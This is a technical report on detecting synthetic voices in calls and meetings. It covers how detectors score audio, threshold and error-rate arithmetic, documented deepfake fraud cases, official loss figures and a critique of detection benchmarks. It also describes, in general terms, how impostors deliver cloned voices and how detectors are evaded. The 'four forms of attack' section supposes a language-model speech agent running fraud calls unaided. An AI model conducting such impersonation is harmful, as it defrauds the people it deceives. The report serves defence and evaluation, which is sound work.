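# Detecting synthetic voices in live calls and meetings

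## How synthetic-voice detectors work, and how a live call differs from a clip

Synthetic-voice detectors automatically distinguish synthetic speech, which a computer model has produced or altered, from genuine human speech, which research papers call bona fide. The field grew out of speaker verification, which lets a customer log in to a bank by voice. Synthetic speech could fool these systems, so researchers built countermeasures and compared them in a series of public competitions called ASVspoof. The same tools now also help people, for instance by showing an on-screen warning to someone talking to what appears to be a colleague.

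A detector is a model that scores how likely a stretch of audio is to be synthetic. Researchers mostly train and test detectors on short recordings of one person reading aloud. Whether a detector still works during a phone call or an online meeting depends a good deal on which features of the audio affect its score, and those depend on how the synthetic speech was made.

### Three ways to make a voice

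Text-to-speech generates speech from written text. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes the usual system as a chain. One part works out how to say the text, so that "£1.99" becomes "one pound ninety nine". The next predicts the sound in a compact intermediate form, and a waveform generator turns that form into audio. The waveform generator may be a vocoder, which starts from a map of the energy at each pitch over time, or the decoding half of a neural codec. (A codec is a method of compressing audio for transmission and restoring it at the other end; a neural codec does this with a trained network.)

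Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One person talks, and the system returns the same words in a voice that sounds like someone else, even while the person is still talking. King lists systems with developer-reported delays of 24, 50 and 71 milliseconds, and judges 50 short enough for conversation. Because a human is doing the talking, an impostor can answer questions and interrupt normally. These fast systems largely preserve the original speaker's rhythm and intonation.

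Voice cloning uses a sample of a person's voice to make a system speak in that voice. In current research systems, the sample is often only about three seconds long. The term probably goes back to work on personal voices for people with motor neurone disease. Voice synthesis has other legitimate uses, and some call centres already use it to alter their workers' accents. A synthetic voice on a call therefore doesn't prove fraud, and it may not imitate anyone.

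### From waveform to score

Current detectors have one part that extracts features from the sound and another that classifies them. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector that many later studies use as their starting point.

The software first trims or repeats the recording until it is 64,600 samples long, about four seconds. It then feeds the samples into wav2vec 2.0, a speech model pretrained on recordings in 128 languages. In pretraining, pieces of each recording are blanked out, and the model learns to pick the right content for each gap from among wrong candidates. The pretraining recordings are all genuine speech and don't need labels. For our clip, the model produces a table with 201 rows, one for every 20 milliseconds, and 1,024 numbers in each row. Other detectors use WavLM, a similar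 pretrained model, for this step.

The classifier uses the table to classify the voice as genuine or synthetic. *AASIST* (2021) introduced one of the most common classifiers, a network of the same name that originally took its features straight from the waveform. *SpAArSIST* (Firc, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. AASIST arranges the features as two sets of points, one for moments in time and one for frequency bands. The points exchange information, so the network can consider an oddity in one band together with an oddity at one moment. The network then ranks the points and drops the lower half; in the detector of Tak and colleagues, 67 moments and 42 bands shrink to 33 and 21. A summary point combines information from the remaining points, and a final layer returns two numbers, one for "genuine" and one for "synthetic", which are used to produce the score.

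The detector first needs training on labelled examples of real and synthetic speech. Tak and colleagues adjusted the pretrained model and the classifier together on clips from the 2019 ASVspoof competition, whose synthetic training speech came from only six generation algorithms.

The classifier can be much simpler than AASIST. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (Ge, Wang and Yamagishi, 2026) describes a standard detector that averages all the rows of the table into one and applies a single layer to the result. Firc and colleagues found that plain averaging did about as well as AASIST on the same features. That is less surprising given that the AASIST part has about 612,000 adjustable parameters, while the pretrained model has some 300 million.

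### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A score becomes a decision only when somebody sets a threshold $\tau$ and flags every clip that scores at or above it. Two things can then go wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine speech that the detector flags as synthetic at that threshold, and the miss rate is the share of synthetic speech that it passes as genuine:

$$\text{false alarm rate}(\tau) = \frac{\text{genuine clips scoring} \ge \tau}{\text{all genuine clips}}, \qquad \text{miss rate}(\tau) = \frac{\text{synthetic clips scoring} < \tau}{\text{all synthetic clips}}$$

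Suppose a detector has scored twenty clips, with higher scores meaning "more likely synthetic":

- Genuine: 3, 8, 12, 17, 21, 26, 34, 41, 58, 72
- Synthetic: 29, 47, 55, 63, 69, 77, 84, 88, 93, 97

The two groups overlap, so no threshold gets everything right. Moving it by hand gives this:

| Threshold | Genuine clips flagged | False alarm rate | Synthetic clips passed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
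| 28 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |
| 60 | 1 | 10% | 3 | 30% |
| 75 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 50% |

At a threshold of 50 the two rates are both 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. With real data the two rates seldom match exactly, so *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025) averages them at the threshold where they are closest. A detector that guesses at random has an EER of 50%. Researchers like the EER because it doesn't require them to decide which error is worse. Anyone who runs a detector does have to decide, and King argues that some genuine speech will be mislabelled wherever the threshold is set.

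The EER also doesn't measure how well a fixed threshold works when the audio changes, which matters a great deal on a call. Suppose some property of the recording lowers all twenty scores by 30. The order of the clips has not changed, so the EER is still 20%. But with the threshold still at 50, the detector now passes six of the ten synthetic clips. The EER is calculated with the threshold adjusted to suit this particular audio, which requires labelled examples of it.

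Many papers use "miss" and "false alarm" the other way round from this report. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), which describes the 2024 edition of the competition, calls a rejected genuine speaker a "miss" and an accepted synthetic one a "false alarm". The survey *Audio Deepfake Detection* (2023) uses the same convention, which makes sense for a voice login, where the system is meant to detect the real customer. Kwok and colleagues count in the direction used here but call the errors "false positives" and "false negatives". The EER is the same either way.

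### What the score responds to

In training, the classifier learns whatever differences separate real clips from synthetic ones, and the easiest difference to learn may have little to do with how a person speaks.

Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* that most detectors respond to traces of the waveform generator, the last stage of speech synthesis, and hardly at all to flaws from earlier stages. They passed the genuine clips from an older ASVspoof dataset through several neural codecs, so the words and voice were still those of a real person. With all but one of the codecs, recent detectors became much worse at telling these clips from synthetic ones. The review also collects evidence that detectors rely on silences, background noise, and very low or very high frequencies that contain hardly any speech.

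Two detectors with similar error rates can rely on different traces. In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) put three classifiers on top of WavLM, identified which moments of a recording raised or lowered each score, and had three researchers label those moments in 100 recordings. AASIST relied mostly on silence and background, and treated unusually clean silence as a sign of synthesis. CA-MHFA responded to short speech sounds such as "s", and SLS to word endings and gaps in the frequency range. Natural breathing pushed all three towards "genuine".

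They then checked this by replacing most of what WavLM had extracted from the silences with the average for genuine silence. The AASIST detector's EER rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, but its miss rate at the old threshold rose from 4.06% to 99.99%, because its scores had shifted as in the worked example. The miss rate of CA-MHFA, which depends on the speech itself, stayed near 5%.

Unseen generators, whose output was not in the detector's training data, are therefore the hardest to detect. If a detector has learned the marks of one vocoder, a system with a different waveform generator may not leave them. Ge and colleagues tested four detectors on synthetic speech mixed with genuine background sounds. The EER was between about 3% and 10% for sources that also appeared in training, but between 37% and 50% for a podcast-style generator that did not, which is close to or no better than guessing.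 King adds that some detectors perform poorly even on a familiar generator after small changes to it, and that the problem will continue because people will keep inventing new ways to generate speech.

### Four ways a call differs from a clip

The speech in the ASVspoof 5 benchmark comes from volunteers reading audiobooks, while earlier editions recorded about 100 speakers in an anechoic (echo-free) chamber. Clips in those earlier editions mostly ran three to five seconds, and the average rose to ten in ASVspoof 5, according to *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025). Each clip has one speaker and one correct answer. A live conversation differs in four ways.

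The call channel is everything that changes the sound between speaker and listener: microphone, noise suppression, codec, network and playback. Benchmarks imitate part of it. ASVspoof 5, for example, runs clips through phone and internet codecs. In *RTCFake*, Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) sent speech through seven real platforms, including Zoom, and the equal error rate (EER) of a detector trained on the original clips rose from 5.42% to 13.79%. The channel can remove traces of synthesis and add marks of its own. The detectors that Staněk and colleagues examined tended to flag heavily compressed genuine speech as synthetic.

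**Several people speak.** A detector scores a call in windows of one to a few seconds. If a window holds the end of one person's sentence and the start of another's, a classifier like those above pools both voices into one score, which may not be accurate for either speaker. To avoid this, the system first has to work out who speaks when, a task called diarization, which is harder when people talk over each other.

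**The speech is spontaneous and expressive.** People on calls hesitate, laugh and trail off. Singh, Nair and colleagues, who work for the detection vendor UncovAI, note in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) that most research has used neutral, read speech, while newer generators can produce laughter, whispers and sighs on request. Spontaneous genuine speech can also make detection harder. Kwok and colleagues found that one detector's average EER was 5% when the genuine speech was clean reading and 11% when it came from meetings.

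**A live-call detector has to decide before the call ends.** Most detectors assume that the whole recording is available, as Singh and colleagues point out. On a call, the audio arrives gradually, and in a scam, an alarm is of little use after the money has been sent. Waiting longer gives the detector more speech to analyze, but the person on the line may act before it raises an alarm.

Anyone choosing a defence, or judging one a vendor offers, needs to know which of these four make detectors fail, how badly, and what can be done about it.

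## What impostors have done on real calls

Police statements and news reports usually describe how the impostors got in touch, who appeared to be on the line and what the impostors wanted, but they seldom describe the sound of a fraudulent call in detail. These details are enough to work out roughly what a detector would have had to deal with.

### Recorded voices

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It invited him to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. The impostor posing as the chief financial officer spent most of the meeting telling him where to send money and then ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Within a week, the employee had made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million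 (about US$26 million) to five local accounts before he discovered the fraud and went to the police.

A senior police officer told reporters that everyone in the meeting except the victim was an impersonation (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). The fraudsters imitated their targets using video and audio found on YouTube. They made the whole meeting in advance and never interacted with the victim during it. Afterwards they sent further instructions by instant message, according to *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024.

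A detector could have analyzed the audio of this meeting, since the sound reached the employee through video-conferencing software and the impostors did most or all of the talking. Because he made the transfers over several days, even a slow analysis of a recording might have stopped some of them.

The Hong Kong reply also covers a smaller case from May 2024. An employee of a multinational trading company received a WhatsApp message from a fake chief financial officer and joined a video meeting that lasted nearly 30 minutes. The impostor told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million. The police believe the fraudster altered public videos and played them into the meeting.

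The best-documented case of 2026 worked in much the same way, with a more ambitious set of impersonations. In Singapore, a victim received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet, and then an invitation to a Zoom meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The police later obtained footage of the meeting, which is described in the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The president, a minister, Canada's foreign minister, representatives of the investment company BlackRock and others all seemed to be there to discuss the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. After the meeting, a fake lawyer contacted the victim separately and asked for money. One victim lost at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in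 Singapore deepfake Zoom scam*. The police did not explain in their statement how the fraud was discovered.

The footage let investigators examine the attack itself, which they can rarely do. The speakers' lips were out of step with their words, which suggested that the fraudsters had laid inauthentic speech over existing video. All the speech also came through a single account, whoever appeared to be talking. A detector on the victim's side could have analyzed this audio, but one that treats each account as one person would have attributed the president's and the prime minister's words to the same speaker. At the end of the meeting, a fake Wong thanked participants, including the victim, for attending, so the fraudsters had tailored at least part of the recording to this victim.

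Other impostors have used recorded voices without holding a meeting. In mid-June 2025, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent one person a text message inviting further contact. These details come from a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. Goldman (2025) reports that the voicemails were AI-generated imitations of Rubio's voice.

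The State Department discovered the attempt and warned all US embassies and consulates, according to Fortune (2025), though the published accounts don't explain how it found out. There was no live call for a detector to monitor, but a recipient could have saved a voicemail and had it analysed without time pressure, which is close to how researchers usually test detectors.

### Calls that may have been live

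In other cases, the victim probably talked with an impostor, but the public record doesn't establish how the voice was made.

Xue and colleagues cite a 2025 fraud in Singapore as the reason for studying synthetic speech on calling platforms. On 24 March, the finance director of a multinational company received a WhatsApp message from a fake chief financial officer. A supposed lawyer then phoned him to stress confidentiality, and he signed a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom meeting in which the fraudsters used deepfake technology to impersonate the chief executive "among others". He transferred more than US$499,000 the day after that. The Singapore Police Force describes the case in *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

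The police don't say how many participants were fake, or whether the voices were live. A detector could have analysed the audio of the Zoom meeting, and perhaps of the lawyer's call if the director took it on a device that allowed this. As in the Arup case, there was time to act, because a day passed between the meeting and the transfer. The fraud came to light after the impostors asked for another US$1.4 million on 27 March and the director alerted his bank. The authorities in Singapore and Hong Kong blocked or seized the money.

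A much larger theft in Italy relied on a message and a phone call. In February 2026, Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. Someone who sounded like a senior partner at a well-known law firm then called and confirmed the instruction. Molesini had his finance department send money to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong. Fideuram noticed irregularities in the transfers and raised the alarm, but €95 million ($108 million) had already gone. Investigators recovered about €53 million.

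This account comes from two unnamed sources in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026); both banks declined to comment. The sources said the callers used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Of these cases, this one is the most likely to have involved a live synthetic voice, because a lawyer's call to a bank chairman about a large payment was presumably a conversation. Only one participant was fake. A detector could have analyzed the fake voice only if it was running on Molesini's phone or in the phone network, and a short confirmation call may not have provided much audio to analyze.

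Reuters also mentions a 2025 fraud in which criminals imitated the voice of an Italian minister and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered.

In November 2026, prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men over a scheme that allegedly took about $129 million. The men were arrested in Spain and the UK, and the US has asked for their extradition, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. Prosecutors allege that the group imitated the voices or images of executives and of lawyers at major firms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), but they have not named the tools. CBS News' *3 allegedly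 used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the indictment describes thousands of targeted companies, with victims including hospital systems and a pet food company. No court has yet tested these allegations, but the case could reveal more about how such calls work.

Scammers also use cloned voices against families and local communities. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call to a mother, and *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes criminals who copied a sheriff's voice. A fake kidnapping gives a detector far less time than the corporate frauds do, because the criminals want the victim to pay before hanging up.

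### Four forms of attack

An impostor can put a synthetic voice on a call in four main ways. They differ in who chooses the words, and when.

| Form | Who chooses the words | Can it answer a question? | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played clips | The impostor, before the call | Only with a prepared reply | Arup; Hong Kong, May 2024; Singapore, 2026; Rubio voicemails |
| Typed text-to-speech | The impostor, typing during the call | Yes, after a pause | None confirmed |
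| Real-time voice conversion | The impostor, by speaking | Yes, at normal speed | None confirmed; possible in the Fideuram call |
| Speech agent | A language model | Yes, with no human involved | None confirmed |

**Played clips** are the only form the cases above clearly document. They suit an impostor who can control the agenda, as in a briefing where junior staff don't expect to speak. An unexpected question could expose the recording, which may be why the fake Arup executive left abruptly. Because the impostor prepares the clips in advance, he can use a slow, high-quality generator and discard any output that sounds wrong. He can also mix in real recordings of the person he is impersonating, which a detector would correctly score as genuine even though the call is a fraud.

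The experiment by Xue and colleagues, in which call platforms more than doubled a detector's error rate, tested this form of attack. They used seven text-to-speech systems and three voice-conversion systems, but generated all the speech in advance and played it into the calls through a virtual audio device. Their results therefore apply more to a case like Arup than to an impostor who converts his voice as he talks.

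**Typed text-to-speech** lets the impostor respond, but only after a delay while he types. He can hide some of the delay by preparing likely answers or blaming a bad connection. His replies will probably be short, so a detector would get little net speech, meaning the audio left once silences are removed. No published account establishes that an impostor did this, but it's hard to rule out for any of the calls that may have been live, because a victim would have little reason to mention slightly slow replies.

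**Real-time voice conversion** is the natural choice for a long conversation because the impostor can simply talk. The systems that King lists are fast enough for this, but that doesn't show that criminals have used one in any particular fraud. The impostor in the Fideuram call may have used voice conversion, but could also have typed text for a synthetic voice to speak, or played a few prepared clips if the lawyer did most of the talking. Converted speech may be easier to detect than played clips because a live system has to start converting before the sentence ends, which may leave more flaws in the sound. But the rhythm and hesitations come from a real person, which may make it harder to detect.

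**A speech agent** holds the conversation by itself. It recognises what the other person says, uses a language model to compose a reply and speaks it in the chosen voice. Ordinary voice assistants already work this way, so the components exist, but none of the cases above is a confirmed fraud by an agent. The main attraction for criminals would be that one person could run many calls at once. That would matter more for scams against families than for a plot against one bank chairman, where a human caller costs little compared with the sum at stake. It is unclear from the US indictment, which involves thousands of targets, how much of the work was automated.

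The forms with no confirmed cases in the table would also be the hardest to confirm, so the table doesn't show that recordings are the only threat to defend against. Recordings are easier to identify after the event, especially when investigators have footage showing that the lips don't match. A live conversion on an unrecorded phone call leaves almost no evidence.

### What the official totals count

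The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, publishes the most widely quoted official figures. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints labelled "AI Related", with losses of about $893 million. That is 2.2% of the roughly one million complaints in 2025 and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

Most of that money has little to do with impostors on calls. "AI Related" is a label that the FBI adds to complaints of many kinds, and $632 million of the losses came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Two categories come closer to the cases in this section:

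- **Business email compromise**, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment, accounts for just over $30 million. This includes AI-written emails as well as cloned voices.
- **Distress scams**, in which a cloned voice pretends to be a relative in trouble, account for just over $5 million.

Together these make up about 4% of the AI-related total. The figures also don't show that AI-related fraud hits older people unusually hard. AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts their share of AI-related losses at $352 million, or 39%, while people aged 60 and over account for about 37% of all losses reported to the FBI.

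Neither the total nor its parts measure how often synthetic voices appear on calls. A complaint records what the victim believes, and there is seldom a recording for a forensic analyst to check. Some people who report a cloned voice may have heard a human mimic, or a stranger crying on a bad line. Other victims never suspect that the voice was synthetic, so they don't mention AI. These errors push the count in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. iTnews reports that the FBI warns its AI figures may be too low.

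Many victims also report nothing, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet. The Fideuram theft began in February 2026 and Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, but the story only reached the press in September. Hong Kong's police did not name Arup when they announced that case; the company's role became public later, as the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* describes. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent large thefts, especially those that involved police from several countries. Attempts that failed because an employee became suspicious or a company insisted on calling back are much less likely to make the news.

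The totals also don't show what share of all calls involve a synthetic impostor, which anyone setting a detector's threshold would want to know. IC3 counts fraud complaints but not ordinary calls.

The numbers are so small that one case can change a trend. A theft the size of Fideuram's would have roughly quadrupled the losses in the FBI's 2025 category for AI-related business email compromise. This is one reason to be especially suspicious of claims that deepfake fraud has grown by some enormous percentage. Another is that many of these claims come from companies that sell detection or identity checks and count the attempts their own products flag. That count can rise because the company gained customers or changed its threshold, even if criminals are doing nothing different.

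The Hong Kong legislator whose question prompted the government's reply cited a study that had reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the first quarter of 2024, compared with a year earlier. The police, who had kept their own count since 2023, had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024, one each in August 2023, January 2024 and May 2024. No growth rate can be calculated from these figures, because there were no cases in the first quarter of 2023 and one in the first quarter of 2024. The August case didn't involve a call, since the gang had used face-swapping software to apply for loans online.

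## How far scores on recorded benchmarks can be trusted

Companies that sell detectors usually advertise an accuracy of around 99%. These figures aren't comparable, because each vendor chooses its own recordings and threshold, according to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* (2026). Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, runs one of several public benchmarks, each of which tests detectors on a shared set of recordings. These benchmarks are a better guide than advertisements, but the same detector can make almost no errors on one and do little better than guessing on another, so even a good public result needs some interpretation.

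### The ASVspoof series

The ASVspoof 2019 test set is now easy. In *Speech DF Arena*, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) ran twelve openly available detectors on 14 test sets for a public leaderboard. Eleven were trained on the 2019 competition's training data, and seven had an equal error rate (EER) below 1% on its test data. The same seven had EERs of 14% to 36% on ASVspoof 5 and 33% to 51% on CodecFake, a collection of speech rebuilt by neural codecs.

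The detector of Tak and colleagues is typical:

| Test set | Synthetic speech in it | EER |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Generators from the same competition as the training data | 0.22% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake track | An extension of the 2019 data | 6.63% |
| In-the-Wild | Deepfakes of public figures, collected online | 11.19% |
| ASVspoof 5 | Generators tuned to fool detectors | 16.24% |
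| CodecFake | Speech rebuilt by neural codecs | 43.36% |
| SONAR | Recent text-to-speech systems | 46.12% |

Wang and colleagues designed ASVspoof 5 to be hard. The people who contributed its synthetic speech could check it against existing detectors and adjust their generators accordingly. None of the 16 attacks in the test data appeared in the training data. AASIST and RawNet2, two designs that had done well in earlier editions, had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The lowest rate was 8.6% among teams using only the supplied training data, and 2.6% in an "open" track that allowed pretrained speech models and outside data.

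By 2026 the leading systems also had low error rates on ASVspoof 5. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, reproduce the Speech DF Arena leaderboard, which gives commercial detectors from Modulate, Resemble AI and Hiya EERs of 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.8%. Their own system, Teffic-Audio, has 1.4%. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), all employees of the vendor Neural Defend, report 0.14% for its detector, ARCAS, in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. The best openly licensed system on the leaderboard still has an EER of 12%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results, because the labels were secret then. The test set is now public, so developers can check each new version against it and keep whichever does best.

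### Choosing the threshold in advance

An EER assumes a threshold chosen with the answers in hand. To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues also gave each ASVspoof 5 entry a detection cost, which is a weighted sum of the two kinds of error:

$$\text{cost}(\tau) = 1.9 \times \text{false alarm rate}(\tau) + \text{miss rate}(\tau)$$

The weight of 1.9 is based on the assumptions that 5% of clips are synthetic, so there are 19 genuine clips for each synthetic one, and that missing a synthetic clip is penalized ten times as heavily as flagging a genuine one. Dividing 19 by 10 gives 1.9. A detector that passes everything as genuine has a cost of exactly 1.

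The *minimum* detection cost uses the threshold that works best on the test data, which can only be found with the labels. The *actual* detection cost uses a threshold that the organisers fixed beforehand. This requires calibrated scores, which here means that each score should be the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the speech is genuine than if it is synthetic.

The winner of the open track had a minimum cost of 0.075 but an actual cost of 1.0, so at the organisers' fixed threshold it was no better than having no detector. Its scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning "genuine", so every clip scored above the threshold of about −0.64 and the system accepted all the synthetic ones. Three of the top four teams in the track, including the winner, had an actual cost of 1.0.

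The gap between actual and minimum cost is less serious than it looks, because the organisers encouraged teams to calibrate their scores but didn't require it. Calibration can leave the order of the clips, and therefore the minimum cost, unchanged. One team's actual cost was 0.2976, almost identical to its minimum of 0.2975. But calibrating a detector requires labelled recordings that resemble the audio it will analyse in use. The actual cost is the relevant measure for someone who runs a detector on calls, but most papers don't report it.

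Dowerah and colleagues calculate an average EER by finding the best threshold for each of 14 test sets separately. For their pooled EER, they merge all the clips and find a single threshold, which is closer to how a product works. XLSR-Mamba, an openly available detector, has an average EER of 14% and a pooled EER of 20%. The pooled EER is biased towards large test sets such as ASVspoof 5, which has 680,774 clips.

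### Two blind competitions

Competitors in the 2025 SAFE challenge never saw the test recordings. They uploaded their detectors, which ran on the organisers' computers without internet access (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025, *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*). The genuine speech came from 21 sources, including podcasts, phone calls, old radio programmes and a dinner party. The paper lists 13 text-to-speech systems as sources of the synthetic speech, although its abstract gives the number as 17.

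Teams had to label each clip as real or generated, using a threshold of their own choice. The organisers ranked them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of synthetic clips caught and the share of genuine clips passed, for which guessing gets 0.5. The best team, from the Politecnico di Milano, got these results:

| Synthetic clips | Synthetic clips caught | Genuine clips passed | Balanced accuracy |
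|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the generator | 79% | 95% | 0.87 |
| Compressed, resampled or otherwise processed | 67% | 93% | 0.80 |
| Disguised to evade detection | 39% | 92% | 0.66 |

Only the synthetic clips changed between the three tasks, and scores fell almost entirely because detectors missed more of them. On a call, compression also affects genuine speech and may cause false alarms, which this design doesn't test. The design could even help a detector that simply treats heavy processing as suspicious. One team caught 46% of the raw synthetic clips and 67% of the processed ones.

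The figure of 0.87 also depends on the organisers' choices. They adjusted the first task until two existing detectors each scored 0.83, and for the third they picked the alterations that had most reduced detection in their own trials. The challenge is good evidence of which conditions are harder, but not of how often detectors are right in general.

The averages hide large differences between sources, which can be calculated from each source's published scores. The Milan detector caught about 99% of clips made with ElevenLabs, a popular commercial generator, but only about 47% of those made with Zonos, a newer one. It passed nearly all genuine speech from most sources but flagged about 55% of genuine clips in a corpus of Arabic speech as synthetic.

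The Milan team's first submission had scored 0.52, and no team started above 0.65. Teams could submit five times a day and see their scores on about half of the sources, and the 12 teams made more than 700 submissions in the first round. Some early attempts were presumably rough trials, so 0.52 may understate what the detector could do. Still, the low score suggests that detectors can do poorly on unfamiliar audio, and nobody running one on real calls gets this kind of feedback.

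Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR Challenge 2026*, distorted both genuine and synthetic speech. Each clip passed through a chain of processing steps that were switched on at random, including echo, background music, compression and brief dropouts. The final test had 102,726 clips in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, with synthetic speech from ten text-to-speech systems. As a baseline, the organisers used the detector of Tak and colleagues as released, trained on 2019 data. Its equal error rate (EER) was 42.6%, compared with 5.10% for the best team.

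Results in the English development round only roughly predicted results in the final. The team that led the development round with an equal error rate (EER) of 1.27% came second in the final with 5.67%. Another team rose from tenth place to third as its EER fell from 16% to 8%.

RADAR 2026 is probably the most useful of these tests for judging how detectors cope with degraded audio, but Luong and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The processing is simulated, and most of the genuine clips are fairly professional recordings with a single main speaker. Half of the genuine clips come from Common Voice, a public collection that many competitors may already have trained on. The ranking also uses the EER, so it doesn't test whether teams could set a threshold in advance.

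### The Podonos leaderboard

Results on the Podonos leaderboard look far better. In the release of 29 October 2026, 13 of the 28 systems have an accuracy above 95%. Two versions of ARCAS share first place with 99.93%, or three errors each in 4,524 clips. Nine of the eleven detectors that anyone can download did poorly, with accuracies between 48% and 63% on a test where half the clips are genuine. These figures come from Selvarajan and colleagues, who have an obvious interest in the result but describe the test in enough detail for readers to judge it.

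The Podonos test is very well designed in some respects. It keeps the labels secret and scores every system at its default threshold, so a badly placed threshold lowers the system's score. Reality Defender, for example, had published an EER of 5.5% for its ASVspoof 5 system, but its commercial service flagged 54% of the genuine clips in the Podonos test as synthetic. The two may not be the same model, but a buyer who had seen only the 5.5% would have been badly misled about the service.

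Podonos also reports how many clips each system declined. Reality Defender declined 17%, including everything shorter than 1.5 seconds, and another vendor, Corsound AI, declined 14%. Podonos then rescored systems that had accepted every clip, using only the clips a more selective system had accepted, and their accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +4.2 percentage points. Leaving out difficult clips can therefore raise a system's score by more than the gap between first and tenth place.

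However, the test audio is much easier than a call. The clips are all in English and average 4.8 seconds. The genuine ones come from three public corpora of people reading aloud (VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS), so the test can't measure much about false alarms on people who hesitate, interrupt or laugh. Some detectors may also have been trained on some of the genuine test speech. VCTK supplied the speech for earlier ASVspoof competitions, and LibriTTS derives from LibriSpeech, which developers often train on (Lin and colleagues used 281,241 clips from it).

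Podonos ran only three of the commercial systems itself, and these scored 98%, 84% and 71%. For the others, including ARCAS, the vendor downloaded the clips and sent in a file of answers. Podonos can check the answers but not how the vendor produced them, or whether customers can buy the same model. A vendor could have studied the clips closely before answering, although there is no evidence that any did. Since October, each vendor has also been able to see its result before deciding whether to publish it, so the leaderboard may be missing some poor scores.

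Podonos isn't entirely independent of the companies it ranks either. Resemble AI, which led the first three releases, has used Podonos to evaluate its speech generator, Chatterbox. Chatterbox is also one of the roughly 25 generators used to make the benchmark's synthetic clips, and a company's detector should be better at recognising clips from its own generator.

Podonos has made two telephone versions of the same clips using phone networks' codecs, one for older narrowband calls and one for 4G and 5G. By late November 2026 it had not published results for them. Those results would be much more relevant to a bank or call centre than the existing ranking.

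Some of the academic models' poor results may also be due to their thresholds. A model released for research often has no carefully chosen default threshold, and one of the downloadable detectors flagged every clip as synthetic, which gives an accuracy of exactly 50%. Another, NII AntiDeepfake, flagged only 0.4% of genuine speech but missed 59% of synthetic speech, so it might do considerably better at a different threshold. Podonos doesn't report EERs, which would help distinguish a bad threshold from an inability to tell the clips apart. AASIST flagged 53% of genuine clips and missed 51% of synthetic ones, about what random guessing would produce, so a bad threshold doesn't explain its result.

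DFBench, another leaderboard with secret labels, also uses 4,524 clips in the same six file formats, though it is unclear whether the two tests share audio. Academic designs are 70% to 91% accurate on DFBench, and most of their errors are false alarms. RawNet2 scored 71% on DFBench and 51% on the Podonos test. Evidently, knowing a detector's design is little help in predicting how a particular trained copy will perform.

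### Why the results differ so much

Benchmarks differ in which shortcuts detectors can use, such as the silences that AASIST relies on. Wang and colleagues cut the silence from the beginning and end of every ASVspoof 5 test clip. Luong and colleagues trimmed it from about three quarters of their test clips and sometimes added some back, regardless of whether the clip was genuine. A detector that depends on those silences can't rely on them in either test, but may do very well on unaltered recordings.

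Other shortcuts make detectors flag genuine speech. *AUDDT* finds that most of the 28 datasets it reviews contain scripted, studio-quality speech. It also tests a detector of the same type as that of Tak and colleagues. The detector often mistook traces of neural codecs and speech enhancement for signs of a deepfake. Call software may well apply speech enhancement to everyone's voice.

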